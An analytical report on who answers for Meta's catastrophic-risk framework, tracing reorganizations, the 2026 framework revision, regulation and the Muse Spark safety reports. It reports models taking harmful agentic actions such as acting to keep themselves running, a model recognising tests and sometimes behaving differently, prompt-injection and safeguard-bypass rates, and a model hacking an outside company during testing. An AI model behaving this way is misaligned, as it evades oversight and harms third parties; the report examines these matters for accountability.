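Nusca (2025), in *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more*, read this skeptically. Meta had promised up to $72 billion of investment that year, and Nusca asked whether a company of 76,000 employees could behave like a start-up, recalling the old Facebook motto about moving fast and breaking things. Nusca was mocking a corporate style more than making an argument, and did not discuss safety. LeCun's complaint in January was sharper. He said many people had left and others would follow, though he was talking about Wang's leadership in general, not the memo.

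The framework gives a better reason to worry about Wang's sentence than either of them offered. Much of the process Meta described in February consisted of conversations, and the wider group of reviewers joined only "as needed". Meta set no minimum number of people and no list of departments that had to agree, so a manager who wanted fewer conversations could drop the wider review without breaking any written rule. The job cuts also fell on the groups outside TBD Lab, where Meta would have looked for AI specialists who had not trained the model themselves.

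Wang was explaining layoffs to the employees who remained, and he probably had in mind the many teams that must agree before a product changes. No report suggests that he meant safety reviews. A small group can also make it clearer who decided something, which was unclear under Meta's framework. But if each person carries more weight, as Wang promised, Meta also loses more when one of them leaves. It therefore needs a written record of who holds which duty, and it had not published one.

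LeCun's resignation the following month had a limited effect on the framework because he no longer ran FAIR and Meta had never given him a public role in approving models. His departure did remove the best-known critic of large language models from a division whose strategy depended on them.

### January to November 2026

In January 2026, Meta created another group, Meta Compute, to set its long-term strategy for obtaining and allocating the computing power it uses to train and run its models. According to News India Times (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, the group's leaders were Santosh Janardhan, the head of infrastructure; Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president and vice chairman; and Gross, who had joined Meta Superintelligence Labs seven months earlier to work on products. The report does not connect the group with safety assessment.

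In March Meta set up an engineering organization for applied AI under Maher Saba, a vice president in the virtual reality division, rather than under Wang. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*, based on a memo that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained, says Saba would report to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. Saba planned one team for tools and another for "tasks, data collection, and evaluations". This is the first mention of evaluations in the chronology, and its meaning is unclear because in AI development an evaluation can be any test of how well a model performs. Saba most likely meant tests of quality, since he described his organization as a "data engine" for improving the models. If he also meant tests for dangerous capabilities, then some of the assessors did not work under Wang one month before Meta made the chief AI officer responsible for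 the framework.

Saba's appointment led to reports that Zuckerberg was reducing Wang's role. NDTV relays claims that Wang no longer oversaw two models in development, Avocado and Mango, and that some of his researchers now reported to other executives. Sources at Meta told NDTV that the new organization had nothing to do with scaling back his role. The headline attributes the denial to "Meta", but the article quotes only unnamed people, so both versions rest on anonymous sources. Wang kept his job title, and in October Zuckerberg appeared with him on the podcast and said Wang had been the right choice, but his responsibilities may still have been reduced in the spring.

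The applied AI organization grew quickly. Tronco (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*, says Meta reassigned roughly 7,000 employees to it. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, put the unit at 6,500 people in June and described engineers who resented the routine work of labeling training data. The difference may be due to rounding or to people whom Meta later allowed to look for other jobs inside the company. According to Stan, even the chief technology officer, to whom the unit reported, called the reorganization "atrocious".

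In May Meta also cut about 10% of its workforce, roughly 8,000 people, and the layoffs disproportionately affected managers. Saba's memo had allowed up to 50 employees per manager. Business Insider, citing four unnamed people, reported that by September Meta was asking some engineers in the applied AI organization whether they wanted to manage people again. Meta did not immediately respond when Fortune asked about it. The offer was voluntary and partly reversed a year of removing managers. Neither Tronco nor Stan says whether any of the managers who left or changed jobs had been responsible for testing models.

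The only report that clearly concerns safety staff came in October 2026. In June, Meta had hired the founders and employees of Virtue AI, a start-up that built tools for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses and for blocking harmful behavior while a system is running. Virtue AI had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute. Meta let the group go four months after hiring them, which Meta spokesperson Andy Stone confirmed on the record (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). Stone attributed the split to clashing working styles and said that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

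People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, citing Axios, says that two of the three founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to report to Friedman, who ran products, and the third, Sanmi Koyejo, to Fergus at FAIR. In April Meta had given risk assessment to a Director of Alignment and Risk, and none of the three reported directly to that post. So they probably worked on product security and research, not on the tests the framework requires. Neither article says that they assessed any model before release. Their departure is evidence that Meta had trouble keeping safety specialists, but it does not show that anyone responsible for the framework had left.

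On 11 November Janardhan told staff that he would step down as head of infrastructure and leave Meta in early 2027. Dave Brown, who had come from Amazon's cloud business earlier in the year, would succeed him. Janardhan would stay through the first quarter to help with the handover and advise Meta Compute on technical matters. His memo, which News India Times printed in full, doesn't mention testing models. This is still the best-documented handover in the chronology, because Meta named the successor on the day it told staff of the departure and kept Janardhan on for months to help him, whereas Pineau had named no successor at FAIR.

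Wang was still in charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs on 23 November 2026, when ANI, an Indian news agency, described him as chief AI officer and head of the division. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) had given him the same title in October. Exame, citing Fortune, puts the core group that builds the models at fewer than 200 people, and closer to 100.

Wang had just published a warning that superintelligence was close and that people could lose control of it. In a follow-up post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he credited himself and Zuckerberg with making safety a priority. He said that Meta had "implemented rigorous processes" to keep each step safe but did not say who runs them.

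## Finding who answers for the framework since April 2026

Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk are now responsible for its policy on catastrophic risk. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, oversees the whole process, and the director, who works under him, carries it out. Meta named both posts on 7 April 2026 in version 2 of the policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Wang also runs the division that builds the models. The director's name does not seem to be public.

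Version 2 appears to be current. Its change log ends on 7 April, and Meta still rated a model under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July. Meta promised to update the policy at least every twelve months, so the next version should appear by April 2027.

Meta announced version 2 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a day after the date on the framework. The company promised stronger deployment decisions and new safety reports but mentioned neither officer. Readers have to read the framework's governance section to find out who is responsible.

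### What the two officers must do

Meta kept the three stages from 2025: anticipate, evaluate and mitigate, and decide. Every task in the first stage is still assigned to "we", with no named officer in charge. Besides closed and open release, Meta must now plan for use by its own staff, release to a few vetted outsiders, and trials on a small percentage of product users. It must make a preliminary assessment before a trial of a model that is likely to be more capable than earlier ones in a dangerous field.

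In the second stage, Meta tests the model, typically without safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the director then assign it a risk threshold of critical, high, or moderate or lower. That threshold determines which security measures and safeguards Meta must put in place before it can consider deployment. In 2025, "senior-level decision-makers" approved the equivalent judgment.

Once the safeguards are in place, Meta assesses the residual risk. The rules on who reviews the result are the same as in 2025. One of the two officers then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the model, and refusal is still not a listed option.

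Section 2.3 of the framework describes the posts in more detail. The director must assess and mitigate risks, and produce the preparedness reports, internal-use reports and framework updates. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director and must provide enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" work. That promise matters because a manager can weaken a safety team by underfunding it, without overruling it. Outsiders cannot check whether Meta keeps the promise.

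Both officers must also confirm each update to the policy. Meta has to update it early if it has reasonable grounds to think that the policy has become inadequate or that staff are not following it. Each review must cover whether Meta followed the policy during the period. This is the first time the framework has required Meta to check its own compliance, but the two officers who confirm the result are also the people whose work is under review.

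The framework still does not name anyone responsible for stopping development. For a model at the critical level, one or both officers oversee tighter access to the weights, but Meta writes that "we" will continue development only under certain conditions. The Chief AI Officer's general oversight presumably includes the decision to pause, though Meta does not say so.

### Whether the director can approve or block a release

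The framework has two different rules for approving a model's deployment. Under section 2.1.3, "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" decides. Section 2.3 requires consultation with the relevant teams and "the approval of the Chief AI Officer". The director could therefore approve deployment alone under section 2.1.3 but not under section 2.3.

Section 2.3 is probably the one to follow, since section 2.1.3 refers readers to it for more information. The passages could also be consistent if the director approves routine releases under authority that Wang has delegated, but Meta does not mention this.

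The conflict matters only if the director wants to release a model and Wang does not. In the more worrying case, where Wang wants to release a model and the director objects, Wang can approve it under either section, and the director cannot veto the decision.

The director may have more influence over the risk threshold, because there Meta wrote "and", not "or". Meta did not explain what happens if the director rates a model high risk and Wang, who is the director's boss, rates it moderate. A simple rule would be to let the higher rating stand until both agree. Meta already does something like this for cyber risk, where a model that does well on simple hacking tests counts as high risk until it has taken harder ones.

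Nobody is clearly responsible for rating a model's risk after safeguards, either. Meta may deploy a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, so release depends on this rating. Meta describes how it reaches the rating but does not assign the decision to an officer. Whoever approves the release must in effect accept the rating, which again points to Wang.

### Who the director is

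None of the accounts of Meta's AI division quoted here gives anyone the title of Director of Alignment and Risk. The closest title is in 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*, which describes a "director of safety and alignment" at Meta Superintelligence Labs and calls her its director of alignment in the subheading. IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue* lists Yue, a specialist in AI safety and alignment, as a director in the same division. She is probably the person in the 404 Media story, but a wiki is weak evidence, and neither page connects her with the framework.

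IQ.wiki lists Yue as a former vice president of research and director of safety and standards at Scale AI, the company Wang ran before he joined Meta. If she does hold the post, having worked with Wang for years may make it easier for her to give him bad news, or harder to oppose him in public. Either way, version 2 includes no way for her to bypass him.

Meta's own documents give some indication of which team is responsible for the framework, but not which officer. The July report on Muse Spark 1.1 lists two teams as authors, one for preparedness, red teaming and alignment and the other for AI security. It names a researcher, Nathaniel Li, as the contact for correspondence, but he may not be the officer in charge.

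On 30 May 2026, less than eight weeks after version 2 came out, Meta was also recruiting for this work. Meta's *Program Manager, MSL Safety & Preparedness* (2026) offered between $189,000 and $258,000 a year for a role that included building and managing safety frameworks and overseeing risk assessment programs. The advertisement shows that Meta wanted this work done inside Wang's division, but not whether the team was growing or short of people.

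Outsiders can notice a vacancy in a named post only if they know who holds it. Wang's departure would be reported quickly. The director could leave, and the duties could pass to a deputy or to nobody, without anyone outside Meta finding out. Meta did not say in version 2 who acts for either officer during an absence.

### The duties at four dates

The table below compares the duties on four dates: when Meta published the first framework, when it created Meta Superintelligence Labs, when it cut about 600 AI jobs, and the date of version 2. Each column starts with the holder given in the text then in force, with Meta's words in quotation marks. "Probably" marks an inference from the reorganizations about who that wording most likely referred to.

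| Duty | 3 February 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 22 October 2025 | 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the risk rating | "Senior-level decision-makers", probably including Chris Cox | "Senior-level decision-makers", probably including Wang | "Senior-level decision-makers", probably including Wang | Chief AI Officer (Wang) and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Review the residual risk | Research or product teams, probably the generative AI group | Research or product teams, probably AGI Foundations | Research or product teams, probably TBD Lab | Research or product teams, probably TBD Lab |
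| Approve the release | "A leadership team", probably including Cox | "A leadership team", probably including Wang | "A leadership team", probably including Wang | Chief AI Officer; the director too under section 2.1.3 |
| Stop development at the critical level | "We" | "We" | "We" | "We", with the Chief AI Officer overseeing the process |
| Update the framework | "We" | "We" | "We" | The director, with both officers confirming |
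| Check that staff follow it | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Both officers at each update; an internal governance function in part |
| Receive reports of breaches | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Both officers and the internal governance function |

The words in quotation marks are identical in the first three columns, although a different group was training Meta's largest models at each date.

For a little over fourteen months, from 3 February 2025 to 7 April 2026, Meta had not publicly named who made decisions under the framework. Wang was the obvious guess for about the last nine of those months, because he led everyone who trained Meta's models. But a committee under another executive might have been approving releases, and Cox might have kept a seat on it after losing the AI teams. The first version could not have named the Chief AI Officer, because the post did not exist until June 2025, but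 it could have named Cox or a committee.

The fourteen-month gap ended only for some duties. The last column now has a clear answer for three of the seven: the risk rating, updates and reports of breaches. The answer for approval contains a contradiction, and the answer for checking is partial.

### Which changes tighten the policy and which loosen it

Meta's change log describes what changed between the two versions. The last column below is a judgment about the effect of each change.

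| Subject | 2025 | 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test of danger | "Uniquely enable" | "Substantially contribute to" | Tighter |
| Response at the critical level | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" | Looser |
| Response at the high level | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Looser in wording, similar in practice |
| Dangers covered | Cyber, chemical and biological | Loss of control added | Tighter |
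| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced models | Those more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or trained with at least 10^26 operations | Tighter |
| Reporting | No published report required for each model | A preparedness report for each frontier release | Tighter |

The new test of danger is the most important improvement. A model now "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor, even if it is not an essential one. Under the 2025 test, Meta's model could avoid a critical rating because a rival's product was equally dangerous. In version 2, Meta compares the attacker's costs with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", so a rival's model no longer has this effect. Meta also rewrote its criterion for which outcomes belong in the framework, and now considers what people could do "without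 access to general-purpose AI". This revision addresses one of the main criticisms of the first version, but the change log does not mention it.

Part of the old comparison remains, since Meta still lets the control group in an uplift study use existing AI models. The critical row also keeps the phrase "uniquely enable", so a model counts as critical if deploying it could uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. The framework now also covers danger before release, so a model counts as critical too if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to any scenario, for example because someone might steal the weights or the model might act on its own inside Meta.

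The log lists "substantially contribute to" as replacing "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both the high and critical levels, which is slightly misleading. In 2025 the high level depended on significant uplift, which was already a lower bar, so the critical level changed more.

Replacing "stop" with "develop with mitigations" as the default is a retreat. Under version 2, Meta may continue developing a critical model if it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta concedes that the access limits such a model needs are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", so work would probably still pause for a time. However, the table of thresholds is vaguer than the text and lets development proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", without defining "acceptable".

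"Deploy with mitigations" changes less. In 2025 Meta could already release a high-risk model after adding enough safeguards to rate its risk as moderate. Now the high rating stays on record as the level before safeguards, and Meta releases the model anyway, as it did with Muse Spark 1.1 in July.

With these changes, more models fall into the serious categories, and what happens to them depends more on whether the safeguards are good enough. Meta therefore gave some figures, which it had avoided in 2025. In cybersecurity, a model stays at moderate or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of the simple hacking puzzles in every category, with ten attempts at each. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it until it has taken harder tests, such as breaking into a network of several machines with standard defenses.

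The figures for safeguards are more lenient. In Meta's biology example, a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests on BioTIER, a test of how models handle dangerous biological questions. The threshold falls to 40% when the requests use typical tricks for getting around refusals, so a model could meet it while giving harmful answers to as many as 60% of those requests. For loss of control, the example thresholds are at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behavior by AI agents. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may raise the biology threshold for more capable models or riskier deployments. Even so, outsiders can now compare published results with published thresholds, which they could not do when assessments depended entirely on the opinion of unnamed experts.

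A model slightly behind the best in the world can now fall under the framework, because Meta compares new models with its own existing ones. The framework covers a model if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's previous ones in hacking, weapons science or escaping human control. A model can also qualify based on the computing power used to train it, although Meta reserved the right to adopt a different figure as standards evolve.

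The change on loss of control affects Wang's own division most directly, because the researchers who report to him would benefit most from a model that can do AI research. In one of its threat scenarios, AI speeds up AI research until new abilities appear faster than the company can test for them. Meta will look more closely at any model that can reliably complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. The full tests then include whether the model can do the research work of a senior engineer at Meta.

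### The builder as approver

There is a good case for giving the job to Wang, because he can delay a training run, move engineers onto safety tests and find the computing power for them. A product team might ignore even excellent objections from a safety officer without that authority. With a single owner, nobody can blame a committee after a bad release, and a journalist, regulator or director can ask Wang what he approved and on what evidence. The preparedness reports should help, because Meta has promised to include its reasons for each deployment and the internal processes behind the recommendation to deploy.

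Wang also seems to take the subject seriously. In his November 2026 warning, he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI systems that improve themselves repeatedly and without restriction, according to *Șeful AI de la Meta, despre viitorul omenirii* (Sfrijan, 2026), a Romanian article based on Euronews coverage. Under version 2, he is the officer who has to prevent such a loss of control at Meta.

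Wang also has to deliver the models. According to Meta's official biography, *Alexandr Wang*, he drives the company's AI initiatives "from concept to execution". Witman reports that Meta's chief financial officer warned that failure of the company's AI bet of more than $100 billion would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Whether safeguards are "sufficient" is often a close call, and even a careful executive who needs the model to ship will tend to judge close calls differently from someone who does not.

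Meta keeps certain tests for dangerous abilities, refusals and behavior away from the teams that train the models, so that those teams can't tune a model to pass. This protects the test results, but the head of the division still makes the decision.

Other safeguards might come from outside the division. Meta says it uses a "Lines of Defense" model, which is common in banking and other regulated industries. The first line is the people who run an activity and manage its risks day to day. The second is risk and compliance staff, who set standards and monitor whether they are met. The third is internal auditors, who check the first two and report to the board. Meta did not say which of its teams form which line. Wang and the director would most naturally belong to the first, since both manage the work.

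The closest thing to a second line of defense is what Meta calls its internal governance function, a team that periodically reviews Meta's risk management and oversees compliance "for product teams". If Meta meant that phrase literally, the team may not cover TBD Lab, which trains models and leaves products to others. Meta promises the team enough access and resources to do its job but gives it no power to delay a release. The framework does not mention internal auditors.

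The board of directors sits above these teams and oversees the company's "product and regulatory compliance", which could include the framework. But Meta does not require the board to receive preparedness reports, hear of a disagreement between the two officers, or approve the release of a model rated high or critical. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can therefore choose the directors, but he has no role in version 2. If he told Wang to ship a model, nothing in the framework would stop him or make the instruction public.

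The design is weakest in how it handles reports of breaches. Meta promises that employees can report confidentially or anonymously, with protection against retaliation. But all reports go to the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director, so an engineer who thought Wang had approved a model against the rules would be complaining to Wang. Anonymity may not be much protection in a core group of fewer than 200 people, where the details of a complaint can identify its author. The governance function receives the same report, so Wang could not suppress it alone. Meta could fix the rest of the problem by withholding a report from any officer it concerns. In April it was still developing the procedure, so it had time to make this change.

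METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, suggests what a fuller arrangement would cover. Its chapter on responsibility for risk has headings on defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. Meta has now covered the first two, but on culture it offers little beyond protection for people who report problems.

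### Who outside Meta can hold it to the policy

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, does the most to make Meta keep its own promises. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Meta uses in version 2 of its framework. These developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

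The law requires a company to describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its framework, but not to name an officer, so even the 2025 version might have passed. But names make a breach easier to prove. Investigators can ask for a record that the Chief AI Officer approved a release, whereas they could hardly show that "a leadership team" had failed to approve it. Looser phrases in version 2, such as "as appropriate" and "sufficient mitigations", would make it far easier for Meta's lawyers to dispute a breach.

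Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. In version 2, Meta reflected the second duty by promising to give "relevant authorities" a summary of its internal assessments. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. Meta met this deadline however it is interpreted, because it published version 2 almost at once. Its justification is thin, because the change log lists what Meta replaced but not why it dropped "stop", and the announcement contains only general remarks about more capable models needing better protections.

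Senate Bill 53 also requires a channel for anonymous reports from employees, with monthly updates to the person who reported. Meta already had a general whistleblower policy in April, which may have been enough to meet this requirement. Companies must share these reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except with an officer whom the report accuses. Version 2 has no such exception.

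A $1 million penalty is trivial for Meta, which planned to invest up to $72 billion in 2025. A public finding that Meta had ignored its own safety policy would probably hurt the company more.

The possible fines are much larger in Europe, and for Meta they could reach several billion dollars. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and can require assessments before a release, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The Act's lighter treatment of open models does not extend to those that pose systemic risks, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

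Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which companies can use to show compliance with the Act. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, had criticized the EU's whole approach. Meta must still comply with the Act, but not with the code's rules on who does what. Those rules require a developer to have an executive who supports and monitors its risk management and is not also responsible for research or product development. Wang is responsible for both, so if Meta had signed, it would need someone else in that job. Meta may have such a person in its internal governance function, but version 2 does not identify one. Oddly, Meta's rule for updating version 2, which includes reviews of "adequacy" and "adherence" every twelve months, closely resembles the one in the code.

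Meta and five other technology companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. AP reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An outside auditor and a board committee responsible for AI risk would provide the independent checks that version 2 lacks, so Meta could improve its framework considerably by writing them into the next version. It has no legal obligation to do so, because the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

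Independent graders have no power over a company beyond embarrassing it. SaferAI's 2025 ratings put Meta below the median for risk governance, but they were based on the first version of the framework. Version 2 should earn a higher mark for defined risk owners. Wang probably would not count as an executive risk officer, since his main job is building the models that create the risk. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives letter grades for broad domains, so naming two officers may not be enough to change Meta's grade.

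## Checking the named roles against the Muse releases

Meta has applied version 2 of its framework to at least three closed models, all in the Muse Spark family. It tested each one, gave it a risk level in every domain and published the results, so the basic process works. The framework has been less useful for identifying who made the decisions. In April 2026 Meta wrote that the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk had decided the risk levels. In July, when it opened a more capable model to outside developers, it mentioned neither officer. In August Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, and an unnamed spokesperson gave the explanation.

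### The risk level of each model

Meta put Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, into its assistant, Meta AI, on 8 April 2026. Muse Spark Contemplating, which uses several AI agents to work on a question and reasons for longer, followed in June. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* that version 1.1 came out on 9 July with a paid tier for developers.

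The levels below come from Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (28 April), its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (3 June 2026), and the July evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1. The ratings for the three domains apply before safeguards.

| Model | Where people could use it | Chemical and biological | Cyber | Loss of control | All domains, after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
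| Muse Spark | Meta AI | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | Meta AI, chat only | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta AI and a paid interface for developers | High | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Meta justified each release on the basis of the last column. The April and June ratings are valid only if Meta keeps the weights, because Meta did not test what people could do by fine-tuning the models for harm. They would not apply to an open-weight model such as Muse Glimmer.

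Meta has also released later versions, including Muse Spark 1.3, which was available by early September according to the technology company IntuitionLabs. Meta does not seem to have published a preparedness report for 1.3. Version 2 of the framework may not require one, since a modification that Meta considers minor inherits the risk level of the model it builds on.

### What the tests found

The table gives Meta's own scores, in percent. It did not rerun the hacking tests on Contemplating.

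| Test | Muse Spark | Contemplating | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments (VCT) | 49.7 | 51.9 | 52.0 |
| Refusing dangerous biology requests (BioTIER) | 98.0 | 95.4 | 97.7 |
| Solving hacking puzzles at the first attempt (Cybench) | 65.4 | Not rerun | 92.9 |
| Completing harder hacking scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 0.0 | Not rerun | 0.5 |
| Staying honest under pressure (MASK) | 89.1 | 82.5 | 95.7 |
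| Harmful actions when working as an agent (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7 | Not on the scorecard | 1.1 |

Muse Spark's most worrying results were in chemistry and biology. It correctly answered 88.4% of a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, while experts had scored about 60% on part of the same set. Meta also tested it on the practical steps of an attack, such as acquiring and producing an agent. The model scored 66.7% on the chemical steps, 50.0% on the biological ones and 92.0% on carrying out an operation. Meta concluded that it could not rule out the model contributing substantially to an attack.

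Muse Spark's safeguards were refusals, systems that detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of what users do over long periods. Meta withheld the details to avoid weakening the safeguards, so outsiders can check only the refusal figures, which are good. Muse Spark refused 98.0% of the BioTIER requests, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Its rate was also well above the 80% that Meta gave as an example in version 2.

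Meta left one of the three outcomes in this domain largely unassessed. It did not fully test whether Muse Spark could help a group with extensive resources develop a new kind of biological weapon, and promised to do so when a later deployment called for it. Opening Muse Spark 1.1 to developers looks like such a deployment, and the model's average score with biological design software had risen from 39.2% to 55.2%. But Meta's July summary gave no rating for new weapons, though it rated the model high for the two outcomes Meta had already assessed.

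The cyber rating changed within three months. Muse Spark's 65.4% is a first-attempt average over all categories, so we can't tell from it whether the model reached version 2's mark of 75% in any one category. Its zero on the harder scenarios does support Meta's rating of moderate or lower. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 92.9%, clearly past the mark. It scored only 0.5% on the harder scenarios, against 26.0% for GPT-5.5. Meta could have used that score to argue for a lower rating, but it took the more cautious course and treated the model as high risk.

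Meta then added cyber safeguards of the same kinds as the biological ones. In one of Meta's own tests, attempts to get help with cyberattacks succeeded 2.8% of the time with Muse Spark 1.1, compared with 39.1% for GPT-5.5 and 42.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. But Muse Spark 1.1 also refused 5.7% of harmless cyber requests, while GPT-5.5 refused 1.3%.

Meta assumed that Contemplating could hack no better than Muse Spark. Its main reason was that people could use Contemplating only in a chat window, without the tools that hacking requires, and that reason is sound. Meta also argued that Contemplating would hack no better with the same amount of computation, but this is a weaker reason because Contemplating is designed to spend much more computation on each question.

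Meta rated Muse Spark's loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower" in April, but the model scored close to Meta's example limit on one test. On the Agentic Misalignment test, which looks for behavior such as a model acting to keep itself running, Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took them in 51.4%. In version 2, Meta gave 50% as an example of the most it would accept on a test of this kind, so Muse Spark passed by about two points. Because Meta published the limit when it launched the model, outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the limit before or after it saw the score. Meta pointed out that Meta AI could not yet act as an agent. By July, Muse Spark 1.1 could, and it took harmful actions in 1.1% of cases.

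### What outside testers found

Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests AI models for deception and related behavior, found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any model it had examined. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. In version 2, Meta lists this as one way a company could lose control of AI.

Meta investigated the finding and reported it prominently. In its follow-up, awareness of being tested changed Muse Spark's behavior in 3 of 20 tests, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or affected the decision to launch. Meta also found that the model's responses showed suspicion of being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% from internal ones. This is somewhat reassuring because the most important tests of dangerous abilities were internal. Meta conceded, however, that a sufficiently sophisticated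 model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioral tests alone cannot rule this out.

Apollo's finding also makes the July improvement harder to interpret. Agentic Misalignment is a public test, and between April and July, Muse Spark's score on Google DeepMind's tests of situational awareness, roughly how well a model understands its own circumstances, rose from 29.3% to 55.1%. The model may have become better behaved or better at noticing when it should behave well, and probably both happened to some extent.

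Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested whether instructions hidden in a web page or file could hijack Muse Spark. The attacks succeeded on 6.7% of first attempts, a higher rate than for any of the three rivals Meta listed. The rate for Muse Spark 1.1 was 0.3%. An outside team of human testers also found a handful of ways around Muse Spark's safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch.

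### What the 2025 rule would have required

Meta wrote that it had developed and evaluated Muse Spark under version 2, but version 2 is dated the day before the launch. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's team had spent the previous nine months rebuilding its AI technology. For nearly all of that time, the published policy was the 2025 one, whose instruction for a high-risk model was "do not release". Meta may have been working from a draft of version 2. If so, its staff were following a different policy from the one the public could read.

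The old instruction would probably have caused only a delay, since the 2025 text also let Meta release a model once safeguards had reduced its risk to moderate.

Both models would also probably have fallen short of the high level in 2025, when Meta could count only what a model added to existing ones. In April one unnamed open-weight model scored 53.3%, 56.3% and 92.0% on the three tests of practical attack steps, close to Muse Spark's results and better on one test. In July GPT-5.5 outscored Muse Spark 1.1 on all the main hacking tests. A strict reader of the old text could have rated both Meta models moderate. The high ratings are therefore the best evidence that replacing "uniquely enable" made a practical difference.

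### Who approved the releases

Meta's promised accounts of the internal process behind each release became shorter as the stakes rose:

- April, Muse Spark. Meta named the two officers as the key decision-makers on the risk levels. They worked with the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams, and the review ended in agreement on where to deploy the model and "sign-off on the risk threshold determinations".
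- June, Contemplating. Meta referred to oversight by "key decision-makers such as" the two officers and relied on the April process for the rest.
- July, Muse Spark 1.1. Meta wrote a single paragraph with no officer in it, although in the introduction to the same report it had promised to describe the process behind the release.

Even in April, Meta did not write that either officer had approved the release. It recorded their part in the risk levels, but one of the framework's two wordings gives the power of approval to the Chief AI Officer alone. Meta may have seen no need to repeat itself in June, when little had changed. July was different because Muse Spark 1.1 was the first of these models with a possible high rating for hacking and the first that developers could build into their own software.

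The same two teams, one for preparedness and red teaming and one for security, signed the July report and the other two reports. The aggregator PulseAugur's listing of the April report also names individual researchers, including Cristina Menghini, Peter Ney and Nathaniel Li. So outsiders can find out who ran the tests more easily than who acted on the results.

In April the only contact was Summer Yue, Wang's former colleague at Scale AI. In June Meta listed Li and Yue, and in July only Li. This is the best public evidence so far that Yue was the Director of Alignment and Risk, since that officer is responsible for the preparedness reports. A contact address does not prove it, though, and her absence in July may mean only that Li handled that report. The post could also have changed hands without outsiders knowing, since its holder is not named.

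### The August hacking incident

On 5 August 2026 Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing. Reuters (2026) reported Meta's explanation that Irregular, an independent testing company, had mistakenly given the model internet access. The model then exploited a security weakness in the other company's systems. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited people familiar with the matter who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had made changes inside those systems.

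Meta did not name the model in its disclosure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page also attributes the attack only to "one of Meta's AI models". The model was probably Muse Spark 1.1, but that identification depends on anonymous sources.

Irregular accepted that its test environment was at fault. It said the problem was the same one Anthropic had recently disclosed and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test system), according to Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system*. Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network* adds that, by Meta's account, Irregular told Meta immediately.

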